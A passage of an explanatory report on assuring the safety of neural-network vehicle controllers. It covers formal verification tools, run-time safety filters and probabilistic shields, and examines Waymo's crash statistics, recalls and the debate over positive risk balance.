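This rate is eleven times the simulated one, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Making the car safer inside the simulator would hardly change it. The developer would do better to spend the money finding out what the simulator omits.

A simulation with known weaknesses can still shorten a road test. Zhao and colleagues accept it as one source for the assessor's starting belief. In their example, simulated driving that raised this belief from 50% to 90% would reduce the distance the car must drive without a death from 273 million miles to 69 million. If the assessor later learned that the simulator had no pedestrians who crouch or fall, the assessor would have to lower the belief, and the car would have to drive many of the miles the simulation had saved.

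## Proofs and run-time safety filters

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many situations at once, such as every distance from 0 to 2 metres between a vehicle and a person, whereas a road or simulator test covers only the situations it includes. Researchers can now prove some properties of trained networks. Where that is too hard, a developer can instead add a simpler program that overrides the network when necessary.

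### A network with two neurons

Suppose a toy version of the warehouse controller has only two neurons. Its input is the distance d to the nearest person, in metres, and its output is a target speed y, in metres per second:

y = 0.8 · max(0, d) − 0.7 · max(0, d − 1)

Each "max" term is a neuron of a common type that outputs zero when its input is negative. The developer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1 when d is between 0 and 2.

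The quickest method bounds each neuron separately. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so y is at most 0.8 × 2 − 0.7 × 0 = 1.6. This bound is over the limit, but the network may still be safe, because no single distance produces both a first output of 2 and a second output of 0.

A better method splits the range at d = 1, where the second neuron switches on. Below 1 metre, y = 0.8d, which is at most 0.8. Above 1 metre, both neurons are on and

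y = 0.8d − 0.7(d − 1) = 0.7 + 0.1d

which is at most 0.9. So the target speed stays below 1 m/s for every distance in the range.

Two neurons have at most four combinations of on and off. With 300 neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, too many for any program to check one by one. The best tools use linear formulas like the one above to bound many combinations at once, and split the range further only where the bound is too loose. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, note that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

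### Large networks, small regions

The developers of these tools hold a contest every year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) compared seven tools on 25 sets of problems, with networks of 275 to 138 million parameters. For the largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, the tools had to prove that small changes to an image, affecting anything from one pixel to all of them, could not change the classifier's answer. In the results of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a tool called α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 properties.

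The range of inputs that a proof has to cover is therefore a bigger obstacle than the number of parameters. In one set of problems in the 2025 contest, the proofs covered movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre by a robot's camera indoors. The warehouse vehicle, at 1 m/s, moves 10,000 times as far between two decisions.

Proofs about small networks can cover much more. In another set, of nine control tasks, the tools had to prove a safety property for every state within wide bounds. Those networks had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and the systems they controlled had two to six state variables. The type of network matters too. The vision transformers in the contest, a newer kind of image network, had only two or three layers and classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

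The tools sometimes make mistakes. In the main part of the 2025 contest, the organisers counted five wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, the runner-up, and none from α,β-CROWN, the winner. In 2026, one tool received penalties for 54 answers on a set of 1,080 problems that two other tools solved completely. Kaulen and colleagues also found inputs that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. A certifier would therefore want to know whether a proof holds for the chip in the product. The organisers hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

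### Adding the vehicle's motion

A proof about the vehicle has to include its motion as well as the network, because the vehicle takes time to slow to its target speed. If it is travelling at 3 m/s when a person comes within 2 metres, it will still be going too fast while it brakes, even if the target speed is below 1 m/s.

To do this, a tool starts with a region of possible positions and speeds. It bounds the network's outputs over that region, uses the equations of motion to work out where the vehicle could be a moment later, and repeats. The result is a *reachable set*, which contains every state the vehicle could reach. If this set never touches the unsafe region, the vehicle is safe for the period covered.

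Sasaki and colleagues report results for four tools on 12 such tasks. In one, a car drives at about 30 m/s, between 79 and 100 metres behind another car that suddenly slows down. The rear car's controller has five layers of 20 neurons. All four tools proved that, for the next five seconds, the gap would stay above 10 metres plus the distance the rear car travels in 1.4 seconds. The table gives the results of three tools on this task and some harder ones.

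| Task | Hidden layers | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car for 5 s | 5 × 20 neurons | Proved in 3 s | Proved in 3 s | Proved in 0.5 s |
| Bringing a drone to a set height | 3 × 64 | Proved in 33 s | Proved in 58 min | Not proved |
| Avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 2 × 64 | Proved in 7 min | Proved in 2 min | Not proved |
| Avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 2 × 64 | Proved in 2 s | Proved in 22 s | Proved in 8 s |
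| Docking a spacecraft | 2 × 256 | Not proved | No result | Not proved |

No network in the 12 tasks had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. These limits are much tighter than those for a network on its own because errors accumulate. Each step makes the region slightly larger than necessary, and the next step starts from that enlarged region. The car-following proof covers 50 control steps, whereas one trip of the warehouse vehicle has 1,000. Most of the tools failed on a pole-balancing cart whose controller acts 50 times a second.

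The spacecraft is the case most like the warehouse vehicle. Reinforcement learning produced its controller, and its safety rule is a speed limit that gets stricter as the spacecraft approaches its target. Simulated flights looked fine, but the calculated set grew too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear rule.

Safety is easier to prove for smaller starting regions, but a developer may need a great many of them. JuliaReach could prove the drone safe only for a starting region a hundredth as wide in each of six variables, so covering the original region would take 100⁶, or a trillion, such regions. CORA proved the drone safe for the whole region in half a minute, so a better method can matter far more than a faster computer. Robust training, which adjusts the network on whole regions of states instead of single points, also cut CORA's proof time in the obstacle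 task from 7 minutes to 2 seconds.

An attempted proof can also uncover a failure. All three tools used to analyse a controller for a simulated aeroplane found a flight that left the safe region.

### What a proof takes for granted

Every proof of this kind starts from the numbers that enter the network, so it does not cover a worker whom the sensors miss.

If the system uses a camera, the developer must first define which images the proof should cover, and nobody has a formula for "every image of a crouching worker". One set of problems in the 2025 contest, on steering an aircraft along a taxiway, uses a second network to generate the camera images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. A proof then covers every image the second network can produce, but the developer needs other evidence that real images resemble these.

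The equations of motion are also an assumption. One set of problems in the 2025 contest modeled a drone with a small neural network trained to imitate its motion, so the proofs apply to that network rather than to a real drone. Assumptions about timing can matter too. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into a target range on time. The fourth, immrax, assumed that the network reacts continuously instead of 20 times a second, and under that assumption the same controller failed.

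The model also includes people's behavior. In one task, a network advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft, and each piece of advice leaves the pilot some choice of how hard to climb or descend. For one starting descent rate, CORA proved that the aircraft stay far enough apart if the pilot always picks the middle option, but they come too close if the pilot always picks the worst permitted option.

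Finally, somebody has to choose which property to prove. The car-following proof does not cover the sixth second or the car behind. These gaps are easier to deal with than untested weights because the developer can list them and gather evidence about each. But for a vehicle with cameras, most of the difficulty shifts to the sensor model.

### A braking-distance check

The alternative is to have a safety filter check each of the network's actions, which requires no proof about the network itself. The filter must slow the warehouse vehicle to 1 m/s before it comes within 2 metres of anyone. Suppose that the vehicle is travelling at 3 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s² without losing its load, and that a worker may walk towards it at 1.6 m/s. The figures are illustrative.

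| Part of the required gap | Distance |
|---|---|
| Zone in which the vehicle must already be slow | 2.0 m |
| Largest error of the distance sensor | 0.1 m |
| Travel during the 0.3 s before the brakes act | 0.9 m |
| Travel while slowing from 3 to 1 m/s, (3² − 1²) / (2 × 2) | 2.0 m |
| Worker's approach during these 1.3 s | 2.1 m |
| Total | 7.1 m |

Ten times a second, the filter calculates the speed and gap that the vehicle would have after the network's proposed action. If the gap would still be long enough for that speed, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it brakes. Every action that passes leaves room to brake at the next step, so if the vehicle starts with enough room, it always has enough. Hess and colleagues call the states with enough room a *safe set* and the controller that keeps the vehicle in them a *backup controller*, which in this case only brakes.

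This argument does not depend on the network's weights, so the evidence for the filter remains valid even if the developer retrains the network every month. A test of the whole vehicle would have to start again after each retraining. A reviewer can check the calculation by hand and ask for evidence about each number in it.

Some of those numbers depend on the situation. If braking harder than 1 m/s² would make a pallet slide off, the vehicle takes 4 metres and 2 seconds to slow down, and the required gap grows to 10.7 metres. The filter must either receive data about the load or always use the limit for the least stable one. It must also allow for people hidden from the vehicle's sensors. At 2 m/s, with a stable load and braking at 2 m/s², the required gap is 4.7 metres. If shelves hide an aisle until the vehicle is 4.7 metres from its entrance, the vehicle must approach at no more than 2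 m/s, even when nobody is there.

### Braking earlier and more gently

A filter that waits until the last moment brakes as hard as it can. If the network then speeds up again, the vehicle may lurch between the two controllers, which engineers call *chattering*. A *control barrier function* avoids this by limiting how fast the safety margin may shrink. Let s be the distance to an obstacle, v the speed and b the strongest braking. The margin is

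h = s − v² / (2b)

which is the distance left over after an emergency stop. The filter allows an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and increases as the margin grows. The margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, but it must not shrink at all once it reaches zero. For h to be a valid barrier function, every state in the safe set must have at least one available action that satisfies the inequality. Among the actions that do, the filter picks the one closest to the network's choice.

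Hess and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that starts 8 metres from an obstacle at 6 m/s, controlled by a network that never brakes. The strongest braking is 5 m/s², so an emergency stop takes 36/10 = 3.6 metres. A simple switching filter brakes fully, but only when the vehicle is 3.6 metres away. With α(h) = 2h, the barrier filter starts braking earlier and more gently, 6.6 metres from the obstacle, when the margin h beyond the stopping distance is 3 metres. At that point the vehicle is using up 6 metres of margin per second, the most that the inequality permits.

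The standard inequality assumes that nothing disturbs the vehicle. A robust version requires the inequality to hold under the worst disturbance within a stated limit, such as the slipperiest floor the vehicle may drive on.

For a vehicle moving in a straight line, h is easy to write down. For more complicated machines there is no general method for finding it, and functions designed by hand tend to be overcautious. A computer can calculate the largest possible safe set, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A third type of filter plans a complete stop at every step and lets the network's action through only if such a plan exists. It needs an accurate model and must finish planning in time.

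### An allowance of risk

A braking check assumes a worst case and rules it out. If every action carries some risk, a *shield* can instead limit the total probability of failure. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) describes a method that first calculates an upper estimate of the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from each state. The controller then starts each run with a risk allowance, p, which it must divide among the possible next states.

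Suppose the allowance is 1%. Driving on leads to open floor with a probability of 90%, where the lowest achievable risk is zero, and to a crowded aisle with a probability of 10%, where it is 4%. The average is 0.4%, so the shield permits driving on. The controller could then set an allowance of 4% for the aisle and 0.67% for the open floor, which average to the original 1%. If the aisle's lowest risk were 20%, the average would be 2%, so the controller could drive on at most half the time, at random, and would have to choose a risk-free action otherwise.

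Whatever the controller learns within these limits, the probability that a run ever reaches an unsafe state is at most p. This is a chance constraint without discounting or a time limit, and it holds during training as well as afterwards, but it still permits accidents. In one task, the controller moves around a grid containing bombs, with p set to 5%. Training takes 250 runs of 100 steps, so the guarantee would allow 12 or 13 runs to end on a bomb.

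The proof requires a finite list of states and exact knowledge of how actions affect safety. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. Their largest task, a version of the video game Pac-Man with one ghost, had just over 100,000 states after they left out the coins. In a warehouse with 10,000 floor squares and a vehicle with ten speeds, tracking the vehicle and one worker would require a billion states, and adding a second worker would raise that to ten trillion. A developer could set p to one in a billion, but the result would mean little unless the probabilities in the model were equally trustworthy.

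The shield was compared with Constrained Policy Optimization and PPO-Lagrangian, which limit expected cost. Each episode ended if the agent reached an unsafe state, so the expected cost was the probability of failure. In the grid tasks, the limits on this probability ranged from 1% to 5%. The shielded controller stayed within these limits throughout training and earned nearly the maximum reward. The other two methods seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned high reward in all the tasks.

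Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suspected that the small limits were the problem, so they raised the limit to 50% and repeated the comparison with three runs per method. Constrained Policy Optimization then found the best policy in two simple tasks and roughly kept to the limit, but it learned much more slowly than the shielded controller. PPO-Lagrangian failed in both tasks. In four other tasks, neither method succeeded within a million steps. The shielded controller had an advantage because it alone had the safety model in advance. Still, the results suggest that tightening an expected-cost method's limit towards a certifier's figure could leave a controller that does very little.

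### Which part carries the integrity level

Hess and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology examined how safety filters fit into functional safety standards. They don't assign the filter an integrity level, but the standards largely determine one. The standards assign the level to the whole safety function, so PL d would apply to the distance sensor, the filter's program and the brakes, as it would with a laser scanner. The network would need no performance level for this hazard, provided it cannot interfere with the filter.

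For cars, ISO 26262 lets developers divide a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent parts. One part can meet the full ASIL D requirements while the other needs only ordinary quality management. Independence is the difficult condition to meet, because if the filter and the network use the same camera, both can fail when its lens is dirty.

Hess and colleagues express the benefit of a filter through a product of four factors, much like the false-braking calculation for ISO 21448:

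risk = rate of hazardous behaviour × chance of a critical event × chance that it is uncontrollable × chance of severe harm

In the ideal case, a filter reduces the third factor to zero. They caution that this requires complete knowledge of the possible disturbances and perfect measurements, and that a real filter can only make the factor smaller.

An assessor working with ISO 26262 may not accept this reasoning. Hess and colleagues define controllability as a capability of the system, whereas the standard defines it as an ability of the people involved. The ASIL rating also excludes internal safety mechanisms, so a filter would be the developer's way of meeting ASIL D and would not lower the hazard's rating to ASIL B. The product of four factors fits ISO 21448 better, because developers choose their own acceptance criterion under that standard.

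ISO/IEC TR 5469 supports the general design, in which a monitor watches the learned component and switches to a backup when necessary. It also describes mathematical methods as a promising way to set the limits, but it does not analyse particular filters. According to Hess and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for logic that supervises and limits AI components, possibly with a non-AI backup.

Run-time safety filters are expected to reduce testing, but nobody has measured by how much. Proving that a safe set is correct could take as much work as validating the original controller. The filter also doesn't identify hazards, so the developer still has to find them and define the operating conditions by other means.

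A well-behaved network reduces violations even when a filter checks its actions. Suppose the filter fails unnoticed at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and an hourly self-test reveals the failure. If the network drives the vehicle toward someone too fast on every trip, almost every filter failure leads to a violation, so violations also occur about 10⁻⁶ times per hour. If the network needs correcting only once in 1,000 hours, the rate of violations falls to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, because a failed filter goes unnoticed for half an hour on average and the chance that the network needs correcting in that time is 0.05%.

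The developer can check the figure of once in 1,000 hours by counting how often the filter intervenes. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without an intervention would support it with 95% confidence, which is far more practical than 30 million hours. Training with an expected-cost constraint could help here, because it reduces how often the filter has to intervene. However, the calculation assumes that the network and the filter fail independently, and it covers only breakdowns of the filter, not cases where its sensor misses a person.

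### When the filter cannot see

Hess and colleagues assume that the filter has the vehicle's exact state. In practice, the filter uses a measured distance, so its proof depends on the accuracy of that measurement. Suppose the vehicle meets people ten times an hour and its sensor fails to detect one person in 10,000. The filter would then miss someone once every 1,000 hours on average. PL d limits dangerous hardware failures to one in a million hours, but every component could meet that limit while the sensor still missed people.

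A conventional laser scanner has the advantage of slowing the vehicle for any object, without having to recognize a crouching worker. A neural network that distinguished people from cargo would allow the vehicle to drive faster past cargo, but the network would then become part of the safety function.

### A car cannot just stop

The braking check works in the warehouse because a stationary vehicle is nearly always safe. Hard braking can throw off a pallet, and a stopped vehicle can block a fire exit. But the developer can list such exceptions, and an unnecessary stop usually delays the vehicle by only a few seconds.

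An unnecessary stop on a motorway can be fatal. A car travelling at 130 km/h that brakes at 6 m/s² takes 6 seconds and 109 metres to stop. If another car is following one second behind, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, it will hit the first car while travelling 32 km/h faster. Even if nobody hits the first car while it brakes, it ends up stationary in a lane of fast traffic. The filter therefore needs one limit for failing to brake and another for braking without cause. Making the sensor more sensitive reduces missed braking but increases unnecessary braking.

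The safer fallback is to pull onto the hard shoulder, if there is one and it is clear. To do that, the backup controller has to find the lane markings, judge the speed of other vehicles and choose a gap, possibly just after a sensor has failed. It may need cameras and a neural network of its own. If it does, the developer has to provide the same kinds of evidence for the backup as for the main controller.

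Other drivers also make the mathematics harder, because a safe set can contain only states from which the car can stay safe whatever the model allows them to do. If the model allows them to swerve into the car at any moment, no state on a motorway is safe, so the set is empty. The developer therefore has to assume some limit on their behaviour, and a certifier has to decide whether real drivers keep to it.

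Simple filters can still deal with particular hazards on a motorway. To avoid hitting the car in front, the automated car needs room for its own braking distance and reaction time, minus the distance that the other car needs to stop. If both travel at 130 km/h, the car in front can brake at 8 m/s² and the automated car reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², the gap must be at least

18 + 109 − 82 = 45 metres

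A filter can enforce this minimum gap without knowing how the network works. But when another car cuts in 20 metres ahead, the gap is too short, even though the network made no error. The filter can slow the car gently to restore the gap, but until then the proof no longer guarantees that the car can avoid a crash.

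## Crash records from vehicles in service

Driverless cars in several American cities encounter cars cutting in, double-parked vans and running children every day, and their records show how often these situations lead to crashes. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has the largest crash record. Its cars use neural networks to recognize other road users and predict what they will do.

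### From 56.7 million miles to 271 million

The main peer-reviewed study, by Waymo's own researchers, is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covered 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers at each of three severity levels: any injury, an airbag deployment, and a suspected serious injury or worse. The largest reduction came from collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes with an injury were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports an 85% reduction in serious injuries.

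Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. Its percentages imply about 183 crashes with an injury, 82% fewer than the 1,024 or so that human drivers would have had over the same distance. They also imply 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 for human drivers. If crashes happen independently, a count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

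The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash:

| Injury crashes | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | −82% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | −48% |

Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, but only a sixth of those in the human benchmark. The counts include every crash, regardless of who was at fault, and careful driving can only partly prevent being hit from behind.

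### Choosing the human drivers

Waymo has to report its crashes to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. The figures for human drivers come from police records, which are less complete. American drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the police figure for injury crashes by 0.68. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, without any such correction.

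The comparison also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles of traffic, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. An operator knows only its own cars' miles, so the crashed-vehicle rate is the right one to compare with its own.

Waymo restricts the benchmark to passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It cannot adjust for the time of day because nobody records how many miles people drive at each hour.

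Like the EU's benchmark, this one includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is easier to beat than the UN's "competent and careful" driver.

### An independent count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) dealt with unreported crashes in another way. The researchers, who work at the insurer-funded institute IIHS, read the descriptions of 977 incidents that driverless-car companies had reported between July 2021 and December 2024. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They excluded incidents on private land, incidents with a human driving, and events such as a knock from a parking barrier. Of the remaining 736 incidents, only 22% seemed serious enough to report.

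Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For injury crashes, it is 0.19, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.32. The judgements are subjective, but the people who made them had no stake in Waymo and reached much the same answer.

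The estimates for individual crash types and cities are less certain. Waymo's rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower than the human rate, but the interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher. Its rate of collisions with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to almost four times as high. In Austin, Waymo's overall rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes.

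The choice of benchmark matters a lot in San Francisco, where Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two studies. In San Francisco it explains a factor of about 1.5, which leaves another factor of 3.6. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from Waymo's weighting towards dense districts, since Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in the city, and the reduction is still 76% with the IIHS rates.

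Empty cars explain part of the result too. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, and 81% of the crashes with empty cars injured no one, compared with 55% of those with passengers. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injuries did. This is a good reply, but it doesn't rule out an effect of empty seats on the injury figures.

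### Insurance claims

Crash counts include collisions that a Waymo car did nothing to cause. Liability claims come closer to measuring blame, because people make them against the party they hold responsible. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers from the same postal areas. In the first study, which covered 3.8 million miles of Waymo driving, property damage claims were 76% less frequent than for human drivers, and there were no injury claims against Waymo.

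*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that in a second study, covering 25.3 million miles, property claims were 88% lower and injury claims 92% lower. Compared with recent car models with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, which largely rules out the possibility that Waymo's results are due merely to its having newer cars. However, the studies are not independent of Waymo, and claims are a rough guide to fault because some people who could claim never do.

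### Do the data support a claim about deaths?

Waymo says that it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It counts deaths under "serious injury or worse" and has not said how many of the three crashes in that category were fatal. It also leaves crashes as "unknown" when it could not obtain a police report in time, and because the total is only three, a few unknowns could affect the result.

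The IIHS figures give a rough idea of how close the data are to showing a difference in fatal crash rates. Human drivers in the study had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. Waymo had none in its 50 million miles, but a fleet with the human rate would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result. Over 271 million miles, such a fleet would have about six on average. It would have a 0.2% chance of none, a 1.7% chance of at most one, and a 6% chance of at most two, so the difference between one crash and two could decide whether the result was statistically significant.

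The EU's indicative limit of one death in ten million hours is harder to check. Showing that a fleet meets it takes 30 million hours without a death, and Waymo's whole record amounts to about 11 million at an average of 25 miles per hour.

Waymo also has indirect evidence from simulations. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with Waymo's software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars would prevent many deaths. But the simulations include only crashes that human drivers had, so they leave out any that only a computer would cause.

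### Nineteen school buses in Austin

Like the EU's figure for deaths, these crash rates are all averages, so a fleet can have very low rates and still fail repeatedly in one kind of situation.

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and along its side while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency reasoned that because Waymo's fleet drove two million miles a week, it had very likely done this before.

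Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted the movements of other road users. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on. The feature and the new prediction method were dangerous only in combination. Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

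The Austin school district had meanwhile documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when its buses were picking up and dropping off children. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether the company would comply. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a recall in December but believed its fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service.

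The violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, describes one from 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The cause differed from the one in the recall, but the danger to a child crossing the road was the same. A safety engineer who starts from the hazard would look for both causes, whereas a software fix removes only the one that somebody has found.

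On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after the fix and that Atlanta schools had recorded six. Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

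None of these bus violations affected Waymo's crash rates, because the cars hit no one. Even if a car had seriously injured a child during one of them, the count of serious crashes would have risen only from 3 to 4, and the reduction would have fallen from 95% to 93%.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Five other cars passed the same bus on 12 January, and Austin's schools have reported thousands of violations in a school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. These counts do not show whether Waymo's cars or human drivers are worse, because that comparison requires knowing how many stopped buses each group met. Waymo's cars may well have been better than the average driver even in this situation, while a child was still in more danger than the law allows.

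### One fault in thousands of cars

Two more recalls followed in 2026. In April, a Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed, and drove into the water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. Waymo had no final fix when it filed the report in May, so it kept its cars off fast roads when and where there was a risk of flooding.

The other recall concerned roadworks. Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into closed freeway sections once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving and made changes, but on one day in May, seven of its cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars either failed to recognize the roadworks or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.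 All 3,871 cars that could use freeways had the defect.

Cars with the same software can make the same strange mistake on one day, which seven human drivers would rarely do. A fleet's failures therefore come in clusters, so intervals that treat crashes as independent may be too narrow. The crash comparison also leaves out freeways, so it would have missed a collision in those roadworks.

Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable crashes of driverless cars from Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. They judged the Cruise car to be at least possibly the main contributor in 22% of these crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo, but they could not calculate how often Cruise crashed per mile. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does not need mileage because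 it compares the mix of crash types across all operators with the mix for human drivers. This can reveal an unusual share of one type of crash, but it would not detect a doubling in a company's crash rate if every type of crash doubled.

### Is fewer injuries overall the right test?

One side of the debate holds that a better average safety record is enough to allow cars on the road, because people die while regulators wait for something better. In a RAND study that Waymo cites, modelling showed that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at the published rates, human drivers covering that distance would have had about 310 more injury crashes. By this argument, a regulator who had grounded the fleet over the school buses would have been accountable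 for those additional crashes.

Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, argue that a lower total, often called a positive risk balance, is necessary but not enough. One of their concerns is negligent driving. A person who runs a red light and hits someone cannot use thirty years without a crash as a defense, and they want the same to apply to a computer. Each crash would then be judged against what an attentive, sober driver would have done. NHTSA is similarly investigating whether a Waymo car that struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 was cautious enough for a street beside a school at drop-off time. The 271 million miles driven elsewhere are not relevant to that question. The child ran out from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries.

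They also object to shifting risk from one group to another. Suppose all three of Waymo's serious crashes had injured children at bus stops, where human drivers would have injured one over the same distance. The total would still be 95% lower, but those children would face three times the risk while other people faced less. Waymo's actual figures show no such shift for pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists as groups. They cannot rule one out for smaller groups, such as schoolchildren or wheelchair users, because the data don't list those groups separately.

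Recurring defects, such as the one involving school buses, are the third concern. A human driver's bad habit affects one car, but a company can correct its software everywhere at once, so it seems reasonable to expect more of the company once it knows about a defect. Defenders of the overall test can object, with some justification, that this holds computers to a standard nobody applies to people, since thousands of human drivers pass school buses in Austin and most keep their licences.

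The argument from delay is also weaker than it looks, because a limit on one defect seldom requires grounding the fleet. The Austin schools asked for a pause only during certain hours. Austin accounts for about 8% of Waymo's miles, and if a fifth of those fell within the restricted hours, about five of the 310 avoided injury crashes would have happened under a six-month pause. Those five crashes have to be weighed against the danger to children at bus stops, but that is a much closer decision than the choice between driverless cars and none. Waymo accepted restrictions of this kind for floods and freeways.

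In practice Waymo does not rely on the overall test alone. It says it decides whether its cars are "safe enough" before each release, through its safety case, and that its crash comparison is not meant to establish this. It also tests its software against a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, which is close to what Koopman and Widen ask for. Teoh and colleagues, whose results favour Waymo, likewise warn that a crash rate below the human one does not by itself make a deployment safe. The remaining dispute is mostly over who sets the additional limits and whether anyone outside the company can enforce them before a crash.

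### New software, new cities

A crash record comes too late to support a first approval, and it is also a weak basis for approving the next version. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because each release has too few on its own. Its fleet had passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, a month before the release that made it drive past school buses. That release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo replaced it. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 16 million miles in that time, over which human drivers would have had three or four serious crashes. Even with no serious crashes, that record would barely have shown that the release was better than a human driver.

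New cities raise the same difficulty. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, so no single figure can be applied to a new city. Its record includes hardly any driving in snow. In Atlanta, Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes, but it had driven only 8.6 million miles there, and human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having no serious crashes.

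## Safety cases for learned controllers and what has been approved

Crash records, tests, simulations and proofs each leave gaps, so a developer seeking approval for a new vehicle or software version has to combine them, usually in a safety case.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts with a top-level *claim*, such as "the vehicle slows to 1 m/s before it comes within 2 metres of anyone". An *argument* explains why that claim must be true if several narrower claims are true. *Evidence*, such as test results or a code review, supports the narrowest claims. The developer must also state the conditions in which the claims hold, including the floor type and maximum load. The National Academies point out that this approach works only if the machine operates in conditions similar to those its designers considered.

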